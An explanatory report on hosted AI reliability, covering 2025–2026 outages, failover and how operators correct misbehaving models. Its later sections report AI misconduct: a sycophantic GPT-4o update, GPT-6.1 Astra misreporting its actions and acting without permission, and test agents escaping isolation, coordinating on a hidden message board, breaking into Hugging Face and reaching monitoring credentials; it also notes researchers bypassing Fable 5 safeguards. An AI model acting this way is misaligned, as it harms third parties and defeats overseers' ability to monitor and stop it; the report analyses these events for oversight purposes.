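If Anthropic uses this formula, the 13.8 hours could be 13.8 hours of major outage, 46 hours of partial outage, or a mix of the two. Between July 2023 and August 2024, Anthropic's API had 1,675 minutes of partial outage and no major outage. The formula gives an uptime of 99.92% for that period, but counting every minute in full would give 99.72%.

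A single availability percentage also covers users with very different experiences. OpenAI's *Users may experience elevated error rate in Codex* (2026) explains that the company's figures combine all subscription levels, models and types of error, so a particular customer's availability may differ. If one of ten equally popular models fails completely for a day, the combined availability is 90%, even though customers who need that model cannot use it at all.

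### Three outages on 3 September 2026

On the morning of 3 September 2026, US time, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed within an hour and a half. Walker (2026) wrote in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three to go down at once.

| Service | Start (UTC) | End (UTC) | Operator's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:23 | 16:16 | An infrastructure issue |
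| Grok | 13:30 | about 17:07 | An outage at a computing centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | 15:17, then more errors | A routing error |

Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives Anthropic's end time and OpenAI's times, and eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* gives the length of Grok's outage. The end of OpenAI's second period of errors is less clear. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* gives 16:15, but the first sign of recovery that Duke University's IT office reported to its users came at 17:04 (Duke OIT's *AI* (2026)). Afterwards, OpenAI warned that some people who control Codex from a phone might have to pair the device again, so some users may have had to complete the repair themselves.

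No common cause has been confirmed, but SpaceXAI apologised to its "compute partners", companies that use its computers (Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026)). It did not name them, though Anthropic is known to be one. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to use all the capacity of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with more than 300 megawatts, to meet growing demand for Claude (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026)). The Tech Capital reported that this capacity would directly serve paying Claude subscribers, so a failure there could plausibly interrupt their service.

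SpaceXAI has a second, larger site in the city. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the programming-tool company Cursor as its users, while Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) lists only Anthropic for the first site. The outage stopped Grok, so it more likely involved Colossus 2, or something both sites share, than Colossus 1 alone. In either case it could have affected Claude, since Anthropic is listed as a user of both sites.

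A failure in Memphis is a plausible explanation for Claude's outage, partly because Claude and Grok failed only seven minutes apart. But Anthropic has not said which infrastructure failed, and only Anthropic or SpaceXAI can confirm the cause. Claude recovered about 50 minutes before Grok. Anthropic also rents computers from several other companies, so it may have moved its work to them, or it may have had a separate problem.

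There is less reason to connect OpenAI's outage to the others, since Epoch AI does not list OpenAI as a user of either site. ITPro reports speculation that people who could not use Claude or Grok rushed to ChatGPT and overloaded it. ChatGPT failed 80 minutes after Claude, long enough for such a rush, but OpenAI mentioned only routing in its explanation. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud outages that day, and Cloudflare said its services were working normally. Some people also complained about Google's Gemini, but Google's records showed no matching incident, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*.

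When three providers are down at once, the timing alone is weak evidence of a common cause. If each has a three-hour outage every five days, at random times and independently of the others, each is down 2.5% of the time, and all three are down together roughly once in seven years. If the same outages all fall within a 40-hour working week, all three overlap more than twice a year. Real outages are more frequent on weekdays and during working hours, so the frequency of coincidental overlaps lies between these two estimates.

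### Switching to another provider

Customers can prepare for such outages by using more than one provider. Their software sends each request to the main model and tries a second one if the first returns an error or takes too long. Switching by hand, as The New York Times did during the Fastly outage, could take most of a typical one-hour incident. Chu and colleagues recommend using several providers because they found no correlation between companies' failures. After 3 September, Charlie Dai of the research firm Forrester also advised businesses to use several models and plan for working without any.

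How much a backup could help that day depended on which service the customer had chosen. A Claude customer with Grok as the backup would have gained almost nothing. With ChatGPT, the customer could have kept working for 80 minutes, until OpenAI's routing error began. For the next 34 minutes, all three services had trouble. Dai complained that customers cannot judge the risk of shared infrastructure when providers explain so little.

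Accelerator capacity limits how many customers can switch providers during an outage. Suppose three providers of equal size each use 80% of their capacity. If one fails and its users split evenly between the other two, each would need 120% of its capacity and may fail as well. If only a fifth of the users switch, the load rises to 88% and the two providers can answer every request they receive. A backup therefore works best when few others use it, and a business that relies on one should check in advance that its contract allows enough requests. Keeping more accelerators idle would cost providers money, and they may have none to spare. Anthropic rented the Memphis site because it was short of capacity even for normal use.

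Two AI models also give different answers to the same question, whereas two delivery networks can serve the same pages. Instructions that work well with one model may work badly with the other. The second model may return data in a format the customer's software cannot read, or refuse a request the first would accept. It also has no access to conversations stored with the first provider. The customer has to test its software with both models, and again whenever either provider releases a new version.

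Switching to a second model during an outage is manageable for simple tasks, such as sorting emails by subject. It is much harder when a program has spent an hour changing a company's code with one model, because the second may misinterpret the half-finished work. It is then often safer to save the work and wait, especially since the typical incident lasts only about an hour.

Some customers can switch operators and keep the same model. Several cloud companies offer Claude on their own platforms, which Anthropic's status page lists separately. On 16 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) rated its website as degraded while the API was working normally. A second route to the same model avoids most of the testing needed to switch models, but it protects the customer only if the two routes do not share a login system or data centre, and it does not help if the model itself is faulty.

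## Correcting the behaviour of a hosted AI model

A hosted model can answer every request on time and still behave badly. It may flatter people, make mistakes it did not make the week before, or take actions nobody asked for. All its users reach the same model on the operator's servers, so the operator can change its behaviour for all of them at once. Noticing the problem often takes much longer than correcting it, because a monitoring system that counts failed requests does not detect bad answers.

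### What an operator can change for everyone

Operators have six main ways to correct a model, listed here roughly from fastest to slowest.

| Method | What it can correct | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | Tone, length and similar habits | The underlying tendency in the weights |
| Filters | Known kinds of dangerous requests and answers | The quality of everything they let through |
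| Routing to another model | Requests that the first model handles badly | Faults that both models share |
| Rollback of weights | Whatever the latest version introduced | Faults that the earlier version also has |
| Withdrawal | Everything the model would have done next | Harm already done, and users without the model |
| Retraining | Behaviour learned in training | Possible new faults |

The system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator places before every conversation. A change to it takes effect within minutes because the model's weights stay the same, but it can have side effects. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic instructed its programming tool Claude Code to keep final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Weeks of testing had shown no harm. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, broader tests then found a 3% drop on one evaluation,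 and the company removed the instruction on 20 April. The instruction was part of Anthropic's own products, so the API was not affected. For the same reason, a correction made in a product's instructions would probably not reach companies that use the model through the API.

Filters, or classifiers, are smaller AI systems that block some requests and answers. An operator can adjust an existing filter quickly but needs longer to train a new one. Filters cannot make a permitted answer more accurate or less flattering. The operator can also route blocked requests, or all requests, to a different model if that model has enough capacity.

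Rolling back to earlier weights works even if nobody knows why the new version behaves badly, but the operator loses the new version's improvements. Withdrawing the model can be faster, since the operator only has to close access, but it is usually a last resort because customers can no longer use the model.

Retraining changes the model's weights, so it is the only permanent fix for behaviour the model has learned, but it can make other behaviour worse. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model in the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures. Its score on HealthBench, a set of health questions, fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, and on the harder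 questions from 27.2 to 22.8. The new version still made fewer factual errors than the August version. OpenAI's figures do not show whether reducing flattery caused the extra errors, but a company that tested only for flattery would have missed them.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT every week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was sycophantic, flattering users, endorsing their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. Infobae reports that one Reddit user said ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine.

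OpenAI had trained the update with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the new signal probably favoured agreement. This signal and other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

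The tests before release also looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured flattery, and OpenAI decided to release it. A slower staged rollout might not have helped. OpenAI was judging the trial partly by the same kind of user approval that had skewed the training, so adding more users would have produced more approval.

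OpenAI monitored the update for the next two days, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Free users got the old version overnight and paying users later on 29 April, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). OpenAI completed the rollback before it had finished investigating the cause, and was still investigating when it published its account on 2 May.

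OpenAI's reversal took a day, while Cloudflare needed only one minute to send out its own in December 2025. OpenAI's only explanation is that it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. The size of the change probably matters too, since Cloudflare had to restore one small setting, while OpenAI had to load a whole model into the memory of its accelerators without interrupting users.

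The rollback could not retract advice that people had already received. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy (its term for this kind of flattery) and to let behaviour problems block a release even when it cannot measure them precisely. It had given little notice of the update because it expected the change to be subtle, and it promised to announce even small updates in future.

### Anthropic's three quality bugs

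In August and early September 2025, some Claude users got noticeably worse answers. The faults were in the systems that run Claude, not in its weights, so retraining would not have helped. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three separate bugs that overlapped in time.

The longest-lasting bug was a routing error. A model's context window is the most text it can take into account at once. Anthropic was preparing servers for a new window of 1 million tokens, and from 5 August its software sent some short requests to these servers by mistake. At first this affected 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%.

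A small share of requests can affect a large share of users. If 0.8% of requests go wrong at random, someone who sends 50 has about a one in three chance of getting at least one bad answer. About 30% of Claude Code users during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some were affected much more than others because the routing was "sticky", meaning that after one request reached a wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too.

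The second bug came from a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. From 25 August, Claude occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or made obvious errors in code. Anthropic rolled the setting back on 2 September.

The third bug affected how Claude chooses its next token. The software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens quickly. A defect in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips, sometimes made this method return completely wrong results. A workaround for another problem had hidden the defect since December 2024. In late August (Anthropic gives both the 25th and the 26th), engineers released new code without the workaround because they believed they had fixed the problem it was meant to address.

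The bug was hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the result could depend on whether the engineers' debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic rolled back the code for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. It also rolled back the code for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it never reproduced the bug there. It then switched to an exact method of finding the most probable tokens, accepting a small loss of efficiency.

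### Why diagnosis took weeks

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback, and it did not open an investigation until late August. Its own tests did not show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's privacy rules also restricted when engineers could read the conversations that had gone wrong.

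Because the bugs overlapped and each caused different symptoms, at different rates on different platforms, the complaints were hard to trace to any one cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change to load balancing, which had seemed routine. Anthropic had to find out which of its recent changes to undo, whereas OpenAI knew which update had made GPT-4o flatter people and could undo it without understanding why it had that effect.

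The correction for the routing error also took time to spread. Anthropic deployed it on 4 September and finished the rollout on its own platform and Google Cloud's Vertex AI by 16 September, and on Amazon's Bedrock by 18 September. Anthropic does not directly explain the different dates, but it notes that Claude runs on three kinds of chips and that every change needs careful checking on all of them. Coordination with Amazon and Google may have added to the delay. The problem was also less urgent on their platforms, since the error affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and less than 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

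### Faults that raise no alarm

When S3 or Fastly failed, programs received errors that a monitoring system could count. A flattering or mistaken answer from an AI model arrives as a normal response, so the operator has to judge its content. Bad answers are difficult to identify this way when they are rare.

Suppose a model normally answers 80% of the questions in a 1,000-question test correctly. Chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 percentage points (the standard error). If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers and every one of them fails, the score falls by 0.64 points, about half the standard error. The test would need about 15,600 questions for that drop to be twice the standard error. If 16% of requests went to the wrong servers and failed, the score would fall by almost 13 points and anyone would notice, but only if the test ran on the servers that customers were using.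 Anthropic has since promised to run its quality tests continuously on those servers.

The published cases suggest that such faults usually last for days or weeks.

| Fault | Began | Corrected on the operator's own service | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: flattery | 24 April 2025 | 29 April | 5 |
| Claude: routing error | 5 August 2025 | 16 September | 42 |
| Claude: wrong characters | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
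| Claude: choice of tokens | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 12 September | 17 or 18 |
| Claude Code: less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Claude Code: lost reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Claude Code: limits on length | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

The median is 15 days, about 70 times the median for full recovery from the 11 central outages compared earlier. Both groups are small, and the harm is not comparable hour for hour, since most people still got useful answers from Claude throughout. Most of the difference is probably due to slow detection and diagnosis, as the corrections rarely took more than a day or two. The main exception is the 12-day rollout for the routing error.

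The problem persisted in 2026, after Anthropic had improved its tests. The fault of 26 March repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning from a conversation, which made the model forgetful. It got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Engineers needed more than a week to find the cause, partly because an unrelated change hid the bug in most of their own sessions. Anthropic released the fix in a new version of Claude Code, a program that customers install, so some of them presumably had to update to get it.

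A model can also misreport its own actions, which makes detection harder still. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model was not always honest with users about what it had or had not done, and sometimes went ahead without asking for permission. A customer who believed such a model would have had no reason to complain. OpenAI found the problem before release, when correcting it required no action in any customer's system.

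### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it three days later. The model has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of these safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

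The US government learned of their report and imposed export controls on both models. The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals from using the models, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models remained available.

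Anthropic then trained a new classifier to recognise the technique. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that it blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and that the service sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and informs the user. The company did not change the core model, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July. Customers of the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds waited longer.

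The correction, a new filter, blocks more harmless requests from programmers during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It had already made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

It is disputed whether the suspension was necessary. Anthropic tested several less capable models, including some from other companies, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. It had argued on 12 June that such a narrow finding should not lead to recalling a widely used model, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers. The company had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders could not properly weigh the two positions. The case does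 show that an operator can withdraw a hosted model worldwide almost at once, although making this one acceptable again took more than two weeks.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The tests used agents, copies of a model that use tools to work on a task over many steps. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and, in most cases, from each other. But they found ways to communicate, got online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that stores and distributes AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

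According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), nobody had told the agents to attack another company. Many were stuck on tasks that may have had no solution, and they looked for ways to cheat. At OpenAI's request, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research studied the agents' records. They found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board and about 700 had joined the attack (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). Some of the others recognised the attack as wrong and refused to take part.

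| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and the internet |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security team begins repairing a damaged internal service |
| 8 July | Agents are online again and have a new message board |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who is behind it |
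| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI traces the intrusion to its own agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |

OpenAI's repair in early July wiped the first message board as a side effect. Another team had noticed the board in May, but the people responding to the damage did not know it existed. They treated the damage as an ordinary security problem and restarted the tests without fixing the cause, and the agents soon rebuilt the board.

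OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, the day it received the alert and eight days after the break-in started. In the meantime, it had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned the truth when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that OpenAI's investigation had found, and Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them.

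OpenAI had tools that could have detected the agents earlier. These tools monitor a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons about a task, but OpenAI did not run them on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after the event and had used what it learned to improve its monitoring.

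### What a central stop could not undo

Hugging Face had to repair its own systems, because stopping the agents did not fix them. The company had already removed the agents by 16 July, three days before OpenAI began to stop them. It closed the weaknesses they had used, rebuilt the affected machines and began replacing passwords and other secrets, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It also advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity. This part of the recovery resembled machine-by-machine repair, because each owner had to act separately.

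Some effects were irreversible. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Some also copied private test data into a public dataset. An owner can delete a public copy but can't be sure nobody has kept another. OpenAI also reported limited use of four accounts on other outside services, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

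A cloud outage can also leave damage that the operator cannot repair, such as customers' own backlogs after the S3 failure. Most of that damage occurs because the service is unavailable. An AI agent, however, can act in many other systems, and someone may have to discover each action and repair its effects separately.

### Can one operator stop many copies at once?

Thousands of copies of a model share the same weights, so they may all misbehave in the same way at the same time. A common reply is that central hosting also makes them easy to repair, because the operator can stop or change every copy from one place. The cases above partly support this. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o for all its users in about a day, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 within hours. But the argument depends on four conditions. Some of the evidence for them comes from cloud outages, and applying that evidence to misbehaving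 models is an inference.

**Prompt detection.** Suppose 1,000 copies each take one harmful action an hour, the operator notices after ten hours, and stopping them takes six minutes. They take 10,000 harmful actions before detection and 100 afterwards. Halving the time to stop them would prevent 50 harmful actions, while halving the time to detect the problem would prevent 5,000. OpenAI did not notice the break-in for eight days, and the complaints about Claude took weeks to explain. The published cases fail to meet this condition more clearly than the other three. Operators also keep finding new cases. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six more reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*.

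Repairs to Claude can take longer to reach other companies' clouds than Anthropic's own platform. In 2025, Amazon's Bedrock got the full routing correction two days after Anthropic's platform, and in 2026 Fable 5 returned to outside clouds later than to Anthropic's own services. A two-day delay matters little for a routing error but could matter a great deal if copies of a model were attacking other systems. The operator loses control completely if somebody steals the weights and runs them elsewhere. Developers take this risk seriously. OpenAI quarantined the weights of the research model after the July incident, and Anthropic is setting up new computing systems to protect its weights better, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

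Facebook's engineers in 2021 and OpenAI's in December 2024 knew what to do but could not reach the systems they had to change. The same could presumably happen to an operator trying to stop a model. Unlike an ordinary software bug, a model might also look for the operator's passwords. In July 2026, the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. They could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring, according to Axios. OpenAI was still able to stop them, but stop controls would be more reliable on separate systems that the models cannot reach.

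Engineers may also depend on the model they are trying to correct. Anthropic uses Claude to review code, and Hugging Face used AI to analyse the July attack. If a company's repair work relied on a model that had become unreliable, it would face a problem like Amazon's in 2017, when the status page depended on the service that had failed.

Staff may hesitate to pause a model's activity because every pause costs money and annoys customers, and many alerts are false. If a pause costs $1 million and prevents $50 million of harm when the alert is real, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real incident is above 2%. But the person deciding sees the certain cost first and may want more evidence. OpenAI therefore now requires staff to pause the activity for the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company eventually wants the system to shut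 such activity down automatically.

Recent events give mixed evidence about companies' willingness to hold back or withdraw their models. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts but later paused some of its most important training. In late November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged "costly delays", and the company had only just gone public. These pauses show that both companies will delay future models even at great cost. They are weaker evidence of whether either would voluntarily switch off a model that millions of customers already use, since Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 under a government order that it opposed.

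### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but anyone who has downloaded the old one can keep using it. After the GPT-4o rollback, a commentator named Roetzer told the Marketing AI Institute that with an open model "you can't roll these things back." A fault in the weights is replicated in every copy, and it may be even harder to repair than CrowdStrike's, because the developer usually has neither a list of the copies nor a way to update them.

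No single party, not even the developer, can correct an open-weight model for everyone who uses it. But many people use these models through a hosting company, which can filter, replace or withdraw its copy for all its customers. An organisation that runs its own copy can do the same for its staff.

Outsiders can at least examine an open-weight model. In October 2026, Cohere, a Canadian AI company, reported that one of Alibaba's Qwen models had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a security test. According to The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* (2026), Cohere saw this in fewer than one in 100,000 calls and published its records so that others could try to reproduce it. Critics replied that Cohere's method might have steered the model, and Cohere sells competing models. Researchers who reviewed the evidence thought the behaviour was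 probably left over from training, but Cohere says only the developer could confirm why it happened. Access to the weights helps outsiders check whether a fault exists, but does not reveal its origin or remove it from other people's copies.

Defenders of open weights reply that independent copies limit the power of any one operator and the damage from its mistakes. OpenAI's update that made ChatGPT more flattering reached all users in two days without their agreement, whereas an organisation running its own model chooses when to change versions. The Fable 5 suspension also supports the case for open weights, because one order to one company cut off users worldwide, whatever they were using the model for. A government could have banned the use of a downloaded model, but it could not have switched off every copy.

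Hugging Face had a similar experience while responding to an attack. Its staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions and first tried leading hosted models, but safety filters blocked their requests because the filters could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Using its own machines also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the records outside the company. Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

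The argument for running separate copies of a model is strong when the concern is operating mistakes or an operator misusing its position. It is weaker for faults in the weights, because every copy of the same file has the same faults, as with CrowdStrike's update. Separate copies would reduce this risk only if people used different models, or at least different versions. Anyone who downloads a model can also leave out the filters that a hosting company would apply.

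Very little public evidence compares the two arrangements directly, so the choice depends largely on which failures an organisation fears most. A hosted model is easier to correct if its copies start doing harm and the operator notices. A downloaded model keeps working when a hosted model's operator makes a mistake, refuses a legitimate request or has to withdraw its service. Organisations can also use both. Hugging Face advises security teams to prepare for incidents by choosing and testing a capable model they can run themselves, even if they normally use a hosted one.
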